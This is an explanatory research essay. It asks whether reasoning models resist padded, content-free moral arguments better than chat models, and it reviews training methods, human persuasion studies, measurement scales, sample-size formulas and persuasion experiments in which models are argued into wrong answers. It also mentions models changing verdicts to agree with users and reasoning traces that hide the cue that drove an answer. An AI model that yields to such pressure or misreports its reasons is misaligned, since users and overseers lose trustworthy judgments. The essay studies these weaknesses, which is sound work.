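# Do reasoning models discount the length of moral arguments more than chat models do?

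## Reasoning models, chat models and two opposite predictions

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their deliberation before they answer, while chat models answer straight away. Both can change their verdict on a moral question when a user argues with them, often more readily when the argument is long, even if the extra text contains no extra reason. Whether deliberation weakens this effect of length is an open question, and two ordinary ideas about thinking lead to opposite predictions.

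### How each kind of model reaches an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token depends on all the text before it. A chat model starts its reply immediately after the question, so any reasoning it writes out has to be part of the reply. Developers shape these replies largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, trained on records of what people preferred, scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares this method with the one used to train reasoning models, which usually write a reasoning trace first and then a response that depends on both the question and the trace. Some models have a setting, called thinking mode, that makes them reason before responding. With it off, the same model answers directly and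 counts as a chat model.

Reasoning models learn to deliberate mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means practice on problems whose answers a program can check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an improvement on the older method because it needs no human feedback. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model receives a question with a known answer, writes its working between two markers, and puts its final answer in a box. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the boxed answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working.

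The most common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares the reward for each of several attempts at the same question with their average, as *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) explains. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and three attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.375. The three correct attempts score above the average, so training makes their text more likely, including the working, and makes the text of the other five less likely.

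Why should this produce deliberation, if only the answer counts? *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the working as a hidden step between question and answer. Write *x* for the question, *c* for a possible stretch of working and *a*\* for the correct answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

$$p(a^* \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(a^* \mid x, c)$$

Some chains of reasoning make the right answer far more likely than others do, so training can raise the model's overall chance of answering correctly by making those chains more common. At large scale, this training produces longer reasoning, which *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) links to better performance on complex problems.

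*Escaping the Verifier* describes this training method as fundamentally limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming. No program can check whether it is wrong to break a promise, so when a reasoning model reasons about ethics, it is largely using a habit it learned on other tasks.

### Three comparisons that often get run together

A claim that reasoning models behave differently from chat models may rest on a comparison of two different models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of cognitive biases, compares DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning sibling DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking version of Qwen3 with the instruct version. This is the comparison that matters to somebody choosing a product, but it is poor evidence of what causes any difference, because sibling models can differ in much of their training as well as in whether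 they deliberate.

A cleaner design compares the same model with thinking mode on and off, so the weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) uses this design with five models and 100 moral scenarios. Even here, "on" and "off" mean different things at different companies. For Gemini 3 Flash, "off" is the lowest available setting, which still allows a little thinking. The "on" setting varies far more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 tokens of deliberation per call, about a sentence, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639.

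Researchers also can't set the amount of deliberation just by requesting it. Kraishan requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 tokens at all three. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,188 when asked to use none. If a study reports only the setting, readers can't tell how much the model deliberated.

The remaining comparison is between a chat model with and without an instruction to think step by step. *Escaping the Verifier* describes this instruction as a simple and effective way to draw out intermediate reasoning. Only the prompt changes, not the weights or settings, and the steps usually appear in the reply. But an instruction to reason carefully may affect how a model treats a persuasive message regardless of what the steps contain.

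Comparing the same model with thinking mode on and off comes closest to isolating how deliberation affects its response to length. But the effects of reinforcement training remain in the weights even when thinking is off. If that training taught the model to disregard empty text in general, the comparison would show no difference, and only a comparison with a differently trained model could reveal the effect.

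Leading models fit the division between reasoning and chat models less well than they did a year or two ago. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* documentation lists thinking as always on for two current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, users could turn thinking off on the older Opus 5 except at the highest effort levels, but trying to do so on Fable 5 returned an error. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also did not accept the minimal thinking setting, so Madur tested the smaller Flash model instead. When a model's thinking can't be turned off, there is no chat version to compare it with.

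According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* page, Claude models now determine for each request whether to think and how much. Varying an argument's length in an experiment might therefore unintentionally change how much the model thinks, in either direction. Docker, whose agent software runs on these models, notes that newer Claude models also hide the text of their thinking by default, and its software requests a summary instead.

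### One trial

A man promises his dying friend that he will spend the friend's savings on the care of an old racehorse. Nobody else knows of the promise. After the friend dies, the man considers giving the money to a children's hospital instead. Is it morally permissible for him to do so?

Say the model answers no, because he gave his word. The experimenter then makes two copies of the conversation. In one copy the user replies with an argument of 40 words:

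> Promises bind because breaking them disappoints people and weakens trust. Here the friend is dead and nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it does neither. The money would save children. So giving it to the hospital is permissible.

In the other copy, the user sends a 400-word version. It opens with remarks on how hard such choices are, dwells on the deathbed and the hospital ward, states each premise three times in different words, and ends by repeating the conclusion, but it adds no new premise. In both copies, the model then gives a second verdict. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the experimenter repeats the procedure many times and over many cases. The length effect is the persuasion rate after the long version minus the rate after the short one.

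The premises have to stay fixed because a longer argument can deserve more weight. A different 400-word message might add that the horse's new owner has offered to pay for its care, and that the friend once said he would not mind a change of plan. These new reasons should move a good judge further. Attentive people respond to added arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students a message with either two arguments or six. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions significantly more after six, while the number made no difference to those who expected to discuss something else. Length can also be a fair clue to quality when a reader has no time to check, if strong cases tend to be longer than weak ones. For both reasons, a model that discounted every long message would also be making a mistake.

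### Deliberation as a filter

The first prediction is that a model that deliberates will extract the premises and test them, regardless of the argument's length. In its reasoning trace, it might reduce either message about the racehorse to three claims and then find that the first is too weak to support the conclusion. The argument needs promises to bind *only* because breaking them causes disappointment and lost trust, but the man may owe his friend something simply because he gave his word. The gap is the same at 40 words and at 400, so a model that finds it in both versions should give the same verdict on both.

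This prediction comes from an experiment on people that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1984. In the design, as Catapano summarizes it in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, undergraduates read an editorial in favor of a campus policy. The editorial contained three or nine arguments, which were either weak or strong, and the students' involvement in the issue was low or high. Students with low involvement found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whatever their quality. Students with high involvement found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones. They had apparently read closely enough for each weak argument to count against the case.

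*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) presents a general theory built around results of this kind. According to the theory, people who are willing and able to think about a message judge it on the merits of its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the number of arguments. Cues lose influence as scrutiny increases. If deliberation plays the same role as involvement, the theory predicts a smaller length effect in reasoning models than in chat models.

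The fit with the racehorse trial is loose, however, because nine arguments contain more reasons than three, while the trial adds only words. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) is a closer match. In that study, 120 students read an interview with a man who argued against environmental preservation. He always gave three arguments with essentially the same information, but they averaged about 160 words each in the long version and 71 to 83 in the short one. The students had earlier listed their beliefs about the environment and what they had done about it. Among those who listed least, the long version shifted opinion about 1.5 points further than the short one on a 15-point scale. Among those who listed most, the difference was about 0.1 points. The first difference was statistically significant, but the test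 of whether the effect of length differed across the groups was not, so the contrast is suggestive at best. The long version was also only about twice as long as the short one, compared with ten times as long in the racehorse trial.

If anything protected the well-informed students, it was knowledge they could use. The analogy with models is less exact, because a chat model has presumably learned as much about promises as the corresponding reasoning model. It may or may not use that knowledge when it has no reasoning trace in which to write it out.

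Human studies also leave some doubt about whether the number of arguments itself persuades people. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a later experiment that again compared nine arguments with three, found no significant main effect of number when the arguments were of moderate quality. In Catapano's own experiments on product endorsements and restaurant reviews, extra arguments made a writer seem both more expert and more biased, and the two impressions largely canceled out.

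*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that prompts mostly favorable thoughts in people told to think about it. So it is almost true by definition that careful readers prefer strong messages, and their preference does not show that they can detect *sound* arguments. This matters for moral questions, which have no answer key. A deliberating model might judge both versions by their content and still accept a bad argument that fits its existing views.

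Kraishan found no sign that reasoning models resist irrelevant features better than chat models, as they should if reasoning traces worked like careful human thought. The study tested this directly with 30 decision problems, each given to models with and without an irrelevant feature such as a stray number or a change of framing, and measured how far the feature shifted the answer. Reasoning models shifted slightly more, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference small enough to be chance. This is evidence against a general immunity to irrelevant features, but it doesn't show how models respond to padding, because the problems were managerial and none varied the length of an argument.

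### Deliberation as an advocate

The second prediction comes from motivated reasoning, which is thinking that works toward a conclusion the thinker already favors. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* also allows for this. Careful thought can be "relatively objective", guided by the arguments, or "relatively biased", with the thinker's existing attitude influencing which thoughts come up. More thinking may simply mean more biased thinking. The theory also distinguishes effort from elaboration, which means relating the arguments to what one already knows about the issue. A person can put effort into finding a shortcut instead. Similarly, a reasoning trace of 2,000 tokens shows effort but not necessarily elaboration.

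In the racehorse trial, a model that reasons in this way would argue from the material it is given. The 400-word version gives it far more material, because it phrases every premise three ways, describes a ward vividly and states the conclusion twice. Each token of the trace depends on all the text before it, and most of that text now favors one conclusion. Training on mathematics may increase the effect, since a model normally has to accept a mathematics problem and work from it, whereas it should question a user's argument. Kraishan cites earlier findings that traces sometimes justify an answer without mentioning the cue that produced it. If deliberation works like this on long arguments, the reasoning model should show the *larger* length effect.

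The human analogy is imperfect here too, because motivated reasoners typically defend the view they started with, which for the model is its first verdict, that the man must keep his promise. The second prediction therefore needs something else to push the model toward the message's conclusion, perhaps the amount of text supplied or a trained tendency to agree with users. If the model used deliberation to defend its first verdict instead, it would reject the short and long versions alike. Its length effect would then be close to zero, as it would be under the first prediction, even though the model had not evaluated the argument. Adding a message with good new reasons would distinguish these cases, because only a model that weighs premises should find that message more persuasive.

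No published study appears to have varied both deliberation and argument length on moral questions, so both predictions rest on experiments with people or with models on other tasks.

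## What discounting length means and how to measure it

To decide between the two predictions, an experiment has to compare how much an argument gains from extra length with a chat model and with a reasoning model. But the same results can favor either prediction, depending on the scale the analyst uses.

### The length effect and overall resistance

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, calculate the persuasion rate as the share of trials in which a model gives the answer a message argued for. They count only trials in which the model first gave a different answer. With *p* for this rate, a model's length effect is

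$$L = p_{\text{long}} - p_{\text{short}}$$

The quantity in question is the difference between the two models' length effects:

$$D = L_{\text{chat}} - L_{\text{reasoning}}$$

If deliberation filters out padding, *D* should be positive. If deliberation turns padding into a defense of the message, *D* should be negative.

A model can be harder to persuade than another without discounting length more. Zhao and colleagues found that turning on thinking mode lowered persuasion rates on factual questions by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuading model did not share its reasoning trace. That result is compatible with any value of *D*. For example, a chat model might accept the short version of an argument in 30% of trials and the long version in 50%, while a reasoning model accepts them in 10% and 30%. The reasoning model is 20 points harder to persuade at either length, but *D*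 is zero because padding adds 20 points for both models. A model that accepted both versions 40% of the time would be as easy to persuade on average as the chat model but would ignore length completely.

### Percentage points or odds

Now suppose that the reasoning model goes from 10% to 25% instead. These invented rates give two different answers:

| Model | Short version | Long version | Length effect | Odds ratio |
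|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 2.33 |
| Reasoning | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 3.00 |

The reasoning model discounts length more when the effect of padding is measured in percentage points (*D* is 5 points), but less when it is measured in odds. The odds are the chance that the model accepts the conclusion divided by the chance that it doesn't. Padding raises them from 0.43 to 1 for the chat model, a factor of 2.33, and from 0.11 to 0.33 for the reasoning model, a factor of 3.

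This can happen in real data too. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives lung cancer figures in which asbestos exposure raised the risk from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.50% among smokers. Asbestos added more risk for smokers (3.55 percentage points against 0.56) but multiplied their risk by less (4.7 against 6.1).

Percentage points are the better scale for measuring practical consequences. Someone who runs an advice service may want to know how many conversations end differently because the user was long-winded. In the example, padding changes 200 verdicts per 1,000 eligible conversations with the chat model and 150 with the reasoning model. Counting these changes doesn't require a theory of how either model reaches its verdict. VanderWeele and Knol recommend risk differences for the same reason when doctors must decide which patients should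 get a scarce drug.

Odds ratios are suited to testing whether padding pushes the reasoning model less hard than the chat model, given that the reasoning model is harder to move in general. This use of them assumes that each message exerts some push, and that the model changes its verdict when the push exceeds a threshold that varies from trial to trial along a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. The same extra push then always multiplies the odds of a changed verdict by the same factor. A reasoning model that started at 10% and responded to length exactly as the chat model does would reach only 20.6%. Its length effect would be 10.6 points, about half the chat model's, purely because of its general resistance. The reasoning model in the example reaches 25%, so under this assumption padding pushes it harder than it pushes the chat model.

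But we could just as easily assume that padding wins over a fixed share of the trials that the short version failed to win. For every 100 trials, the chat model then gives way in 20 of the remaining 70 (29%) and the reasoning model in 15 of the remaining 90 (17%), so the reasoning model again looks better at discounting length.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychology. A researcher who uses a response rate to draw conclusions about an underlying quantity has to specify how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction, or difference between effects, "removable" if stretching or compressing the scale without changing the order of the values can make it disappear. The 5-point difference in the example is removable. They surveyed one year of a journal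 on aging and classified only 4 of 66 significant interactions as *non*removable.

Some results would hold on any scale. This would be true if padding made the chat model more likely to accept a conclusion and the reasoning model less likely. It would also be true if one model's range lay inside the other's, for example if the chat model's acceptance rate rose from 25% to 50% and the reasoning model's rose from 30% to 40%.

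An experimenter can aim for this second pattern by choosing dilemmas on which the reasoning model accepts the short argument slightly more often than the chat model does. These dilemmas should be chosen using separate pilot runs, because some will qualify by luck and their rates will move back toward their usual levels when rerun. If no such dilemmas exist, it is best to publish all four rates and report the comparison on both scales, as VanderWeele and Knol advise.

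### Valid arguments and their invalid twins

A model that never changes its verdict has a length effect of zero, and so does a model that agrees with every argument. The experiment needs good and bad arguments at both lengths to distinguish these models from one that weighs premises.

These invented persuasion rates show what the extra factor adds:

| Model | Good, short | Good, long | Bad, short | Bad, long |
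|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighs premises | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Swayed by length | 50% | 69% | 16% | 31% |

The difficulty is to say which moral arguments are good when people disagree about the answers. Validity offers a way around it. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever all its premises are, and people can agree about that without agreeing on the conclusion. Here is a valid argument for breaking the deathbed promise about the racehorse:

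> A promise binds only if breaking it would disappoint somebody or weaken trust. Breaking this promise would do neither. If the promise does not bind him, he may give the money to the hospital. So he may give the money to the hospital.

Deleting the word "only" makes the argument invalid. Under the first premise, disappointment or lost trust is now enough to make a promise binding, but something else could be enough too, such as having given one's word. The twins have the same topic, tone and conclusion, and differ in length by one word. Any independent reason for accepting or rejecting the conclusion applies equally to both.

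However, changing a premise can also change how believable it is. Here the valid twin needs the stronger claim, which many people would reject, so a careful model might reject both arguments and appear unable to tell them apart. Tests of human reasoning avoid this by asking a narrower question. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes one in which subjects assume that all the premises are true and then decide whether the conclusion necessarily follows.

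Asking the model the same question in a separate conversation would show whether it can find the flaw, while the persuasion trial would show whether finding the flaw affects its verdict. An experimenter could also write the disputed premise into the case as an agreement between the two friends about when their promises hold. The model would then have no reason to doubt the premise, though the dilemma would be less like real moral disputes.

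The human tests also vary how believable the conclusion is, because people can miss a flaw in an argument when they believe its conclusion. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives two arguments with the same invalid form. People frequently accept the one concluding that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but usually reject the one concluding that some cigarettes are not addictive. A moral version of the test should therefore include arguments on both sides of each dilemma, so that the invalid ones don't all support conclusions that models already favor.

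If the long version pads the argument by restating a premise three times, every restatement has to keep the "only" in the valid twin and leave it out of the invalid one, because a single stray "only" could make the invalid argument valid.

Even with good twins, the scale problem returns. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains how signal detection theory separates two things that affect how often people say yes. Sensitivity is how well they distinguish strong items from weak ones, and response bias is how readily they say yes to anything. The theory assumes that the apparent strength of each kind of item follows a normal distribution, and that a person says yes when the strength passes a cutoff. Sensitivity is then

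$$d' = z(p_{\text{valid}}) - z(p_{\text{invalid}})$$

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve.

The last row of the table comes from this model. Sensitivity is 1 at both lengths, and padding only lowers the cutoff, by half a standard deviation. The gap between valid and invalid arguments still grows from 34 points to 38, so an analyst who compared gaps in percentage points would wrongly conclude that padding made good arguments easier to tell from bad ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) discusses a similar mistake in research on people. An earlier study had suggested that apparent differences in people's ability to recognize valid arguments may be an artifact of analyzing rates as if they were linear.

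The full design crosses argument length (short or long), validity (valid or invalid) and deliberation (on or off), which gives eight cells. If deliberation helps the model reject bad arguments, length should have little effect on the reasoning model, and it should still accept valid arguments much more often than invalid ones. If deliberation instead leads the model to build a case for whatever argument it reads, padding should raise the persuasion rate even for invalid arguments, and by more than it does in the chat model.

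### How many trials

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. The same logic applies to *D*, which combines four persuasion rates. Each rate *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the noise, so the number of independent trials per cell is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sum p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. At the rates in the worked example, the sum is 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.1875 = 0.7375. Detecting a 5-point difference therefore takes about 2,300 trials per cell, or more than 9,000 across the four cells.

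Detecting either model's length effect alone would take only about 100 trials per cell, so a study could easily show that padding sways both models and still have almost no chance of showing which one it sways more. Detecting a 5-point difference in *D* between valid and invalid arguments would be harder still, requiring about 4,600 trials in each of eight cells at similar rates.

An interaction is easier to detect if the effects run in opposite directions. In an example from *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, a study had nearly three times as much power to detect an interaction when the effect reversed between conditions as when it did not, although the largest single effect was the same size in both cases.

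A result close to zero needs its own test, because a small, noisy study can miss a large effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance the largest difference that counts as no effect, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The paper also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

### Why repeated samples don't count as new dilemmas

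Running 23 dilemmas 100 times each would produce 2,300 trials and measure responses to those dilemmas very precisely, but a new set of dilemmas might give a different answer. For example, padding may work unusually well in stories about children's hospitals, and another 100 runs of the racehorse case would only repeat that quirk.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model's varying answers to one question, and averaging repeated answers reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. For an experiment that uses every dilemma in all four cells, Miller's formula becomes

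$$n_{\text{dilemmas}} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + S/K)}{\delta^2}$$

where ω is the standard deviation of *D* from one dilemma to another, *S* is the prediction noise summed over the four cells, and *K* is the number of repeats per cell. Suppose that ω is 20 points and *S* is 0.6. These values are invented, but they fit the worked example. Detecting a 5-point difference would then take:

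| Repeats per cell (*K*) | Dilemmas needed | Trials per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| 10 | 314 | 3,140 |
| 50 | 164 | 8,200 |
| No limit | 126 | No limit |

Repeats are useful when good dilemmas are scarce, but below 126 dilemmas no number of repeats would be enough. With 100 dilemmas, the number in Madur's study of moral judgments, and ten repeats per cell, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is typically larger than data noise, which makes repeats worthwhile. But Wang measured this on benchmarks such as mathematics and coding, and moral dilemmas may differ more from one another.

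Using the same dilemmas in every cell largely cancels out the effect of a dilemma that makes both models easy to persuade. The analysis must treat all trials from one dilemma as a group, including its paraphrases and its valid and invalid twins. When Miller grouped questions by passage in a reading test, the standard error was three times as large as the naive one. Kraishan followed the same rule. The study used 12,350 model calls, but only 30 independent problems in its main comparison and five in each test of an individual bias.

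### Which two models to compare

This experiment randomly assigns which version of an argument a model reads, but not which models deliberate. If sibling models discount length differently, the cause may therefore be other differences in their training rather than deliberation. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this problem with a drug whose effect differs by hair color. If hair color is only a marker for some gene, dyeing a patient's hair wouldn't change how the drug works, though hair color could still help doctors decide whom to treat.

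The main comparison should therefore use the same weights with thinking mode on and off, as Kraishan did for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. A sibling pair is worth testing separately, to detect any effects of training that remain when thinking is off.

Even when the same model is tested with thinking mode on and off, the two persuasion rates can still come from different dilemmas. The rate counts only trials in which the model's first verdict disagreed with the message, and thinking mode may change that verdict. One remedy is to keep only dilemmas on which both settings reliably give the same first verdict. Another is to insert the same scripted first answer into both conversations, but the model might not have given that answer on its own.

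The experimenter should also record the thinking tokens used in every trial and report the average for each cell, because the requested amount of thinking often differs from the actual amount. If thinking is really off, the count should be zero. Comparing the counts for the short and long versions shows whether padding also made the model think longer.

Adjusting *D* for these counts would be a mistake, however. If a long message affects the verdict partly by prompting more thought, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. A correlation between tokens and persuasion also doesn't show how thinking affects the verdict, because a difficult dilemma may both lengthen the trace and make the verdict easier to change. To measure the effect of additional thinking, the experimenter would have to control it directly, for example by cutting off the trace at a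 randomly chosen length and asking for a verdict.

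## Persuasion experiments that vary message length and deliberation

No published experiment tests all eight conditions of that design, but several test some of them, mostly with questions of fact. Zhao and colleagues come closest, having varied both message length and whether the model reading the message deliberated, although in separate experiments.

In these trials, a persuader model writes a message arguing for an answer, and a target model reads it and gives its own answer. The factual questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. The right answer is always option A, and the persuader always argues for option D. Only questions the target first answered correctly count, so every successful message changes the target's answer from right to wrong.

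### Replacing a reasoning trace with padding

The length experiment used Hunyuan-7B, a small reasoning model from Tencent, as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model of about the same size, as the target. Hunyuan wrote a reasoning trace, averaging 362 tokens, before each message. Zhao and colleagues showed the target the message alone, the message with the trace, or the message with other text replacing the trace. Replacements made of padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion were exactly as long as the original trace.

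| Text shown with the message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own trace | 65.8% |
| Padding tokens | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's trace | 32.4% |

Padding tokens are blank filler that programmers use to make texts equally long. They contain no reasons, yet they added 16 points, compared with 19.5 for the real trace. Gibberish added almost as much.

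However, a trace from a different model, Gemini-2.5-flash, working on the same question made the message less persuasive than no trace at all, so the target was not responding to length alone. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Because Gemini is a stronger model, its trace may also have contained correct objections to the answer it had to defend, which the target then read.

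The next test used fixed lengths instead of matching each trace:

| Added text | 20 tokens | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 49.9% | 52.5% | 55.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 64.9% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

The persuasion rate rose at every step for all three kinds of text. Twenty blank tokens made almost no difference, but 1,000 raised the rate more than 21 points above that of the message alone. Twenty tokens restating the conclusion added 16 points, and another 980 added about 15 more. Restating the conclusion and adding length therefore seem to have separate effects.

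But repeating the conclusion had little effect of its own. With the total held at 362 tokens, a single conclusion sentence surrounded by padding produced a persuasion rate of about 73%, whether it came at the beginning, middle or end. Ten copies of the sentence produced rates between 72.6% and 74.1%. In the racehorse trial, the final sentence, which restates the conclusion, might therefore have more effect than the threefold repetition of the premises.

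### How far the padding result reaches

This is strong evidence that length can persuade a small chat model without adding reasons. But long-winded users don't write blank tokens or gibberish. A thousand such tokens might make the model lose track of the question instead of making the argument seem weightier. Since it still had to name a letter, it might then pick the one the message had just recommended. Anything else that made the model favor option D would also count as persuasion, so Zhao and colleagues ran trials from D to A as a check. The pattern across models remained, but the rates changed.

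They also tested ordinary prose by raising the persuader's token limit. Longer messages usually persuaded more, though not with every increase in the limit. The text is natural, but a higher limit also lets the persuader add new reasons. Unlike the racehorse trial, neither test compares a short argument with a wordier version of it.

To find out which parts of a message influence the target, Zhao and colleagues examined the attention weights of Qwen2.5-7B. These weights set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. In the case they present, tokens in the conclusion each received 0.63% of the final layer's attention on average, compared with 0.03% for tokens in the explanation. When they hid the conclusion's key tokens but left the explanation visible, the model stopped giving the persuader's answer.

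The researchers conclude that the model attends to confident claims more than to reasoning. That fits the large effect of a single conclusion sentence, but the attention figures are averages per token, so a 300-token explanation would receive 9% of the attention in total, about as much as a 14-token conclusion. The researchers also acknowledge that hiding the conclusion may hide which option the message recommends, which would make it hard for the target to adopt that option. The analysis also doesn't explain why blank padding persuades.

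### Does thinking mode reduce the effect of a trace?

No reasoning model read the padded messages. The evidence on deliberation comes from a different experiment, in which seven models tried to persuade one another. Three of them, Gemini-2.5-flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, could run with thinking mode on or off. Turning thinking mode on in the target produced the average reduction of 3.4 points mentioned earlier when the persuader sent only its message. The reduction was 10.4 points when the persuader also sent its reasoning trace.

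A message with a trace is much longer than one without, so the two conditions can stand in for a long and a short argument. Write *a* for the persuasion rate without the trace when the target's thinking is off, and *b* for the rate with the trace. With thinking on, the rates are *a* − 3.4 and *b* − 10.4. The difference between the two length effects is then

$$D = (b - a) - [(b - 10.4) - (a - 3.4)] = 7.0$$

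The trace therefore raised the persuasion rate of thinking targets by 7 points less than that of non-thinking targets. Sharing a trace raised persuasion by about 21 points on average across the targets, so the 7-point difference is sizable, and it is in the direction the filter prediction implies.

A trace adds content as well as length. Padding reproduced most of the trace's effect on Qwen2.5-7B, but it may not do so on a target that deliberates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking can introduce conflicting content into what a persuader writes. If a trace contains doubts about the wrong answer it is meant to support, a thinking target has more opportunity to notice them. It would then resist the trace because of its content, and might still be just as susceptible to padding. Showing the padded messages to Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off would distinguish resistance to content from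 discounting of length.

The choice between points and odds matters here too. Suppose the trace adds 21 points when thinking is off. If the target starts at 30%, the trace multiplies the odds of persuasion by 2.4 with thinking off and by 1.9 with it on, so the thinking target is less sensitive on both scales. If it starts at 5%, the factors are 6.7 and 11.4, so the thinking target is more sensitive in odds but still less sensitive in points. The two scales give opposite results when the starting rate is below about 8%.

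Real targets fall on both sides of that line. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan, with thinking off, in 54.2% of factual trials, while Llama-3-8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1 in only 8.2%. The 7-point difference is therefore better evidence about easily persuaded models than about ones that resist persuasion. Even a target with thinking on can reason its way to the persuader's answer, as one did on a question about influenza.

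### The effect of one-letter answers

The standard instructions told targets to reply with a single capital letter and no explanation. Targets with thinking on could still write a trace first, but those with thinking off could not write any reasoning. The reductions of 3.4 and 10.4 points come from comparing deliberation with no written reasoning. In ordinary use, a chat model can work through an argument in its reply, and a few sentences of this might produce some of the same reduction.

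Zhao and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of chat models. This lowered persuasion rates slightly on both factual and opinion questions, but by less than thinking mode did. They suggest that the prompt produces weaker reasoning than a trained thinking mode. The answer format may also explain the smaller effect, because a model that must reply with one letter can't write out its steps.

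Another of their prompts does let the target write before it answers. It asks the target to identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why they should not affect its reasoning, and rely on its own knowledge. Only the last line must be a single letter. With Llama-3-8B as the persuader, this prompt clearly lowered persuasion rates in several models.

But the prompt combines room to reason with a strong hint that the message is wrong. The message was wrong in every one of these trials, so a target that ignored the messages entirely would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can also prevent useful changes of mind.

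### Opinion questions

Debatable claims are closer to moral questions than exam answers are. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 such claims from two existing collections and asked targets to support each claim, oppose it or stay neutral. The persuader then tried to move the target one step, for example from opposition to neutrality. Targets were persuaded more often than on factual questions, perhaps because they had no known answer to rely on. The link between length and persuasion was clearest on the factual questions.

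A smaller test used ratings from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The score is the share of the distance from the target's first rating to 5 that the message covered. If a target moves from 2 to 4, for example, the score is 0.67. For Hunyuan as the target, the average scores were:

| Persuader | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Hunyuan, thinking off | 0.90 | 0.87 |
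| Hunyuan, thinking on | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize the first row, where thinking greatly reduced the shift, but thinking made little or no difference against the other three persuaders. The test covered only one small model and did not vary length. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that thinking would protect as much on moral questions, where a target has no stored answer to check the message against, as it did on factual ones.

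### Longer rebuttals from a user

Users normally argue with a model after it has answered, and they rarely attach a reasoning trace. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested this situation with eight non-reasoning models. Each model first worked through multiple-choice questions step by step, then read a rebuttal from another model that had chosen a different answer. The full rebuttal included all of the other model's reasoning, the truncated one left out half the sentences, and the shortest gave only the answer.

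On average, the models switched to the rebuttal's answer in 56.1% of cases after the full version, 43.3% after the truncated version and 24.1% after the answer alone. All eight models followed this order. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 36.2%, 17.4% and 15.9%, and for Llama-3.3-70B they were 86.0%, 72.4% and 49.6%.

These differences can't be attributed to length alone, because cutting a rebuttal also removes reasons. The prompt for the truncated version also stated that parts were missing, which may have made the model more cautious. About half of the original answers were wrong, so the model was often right to give way.

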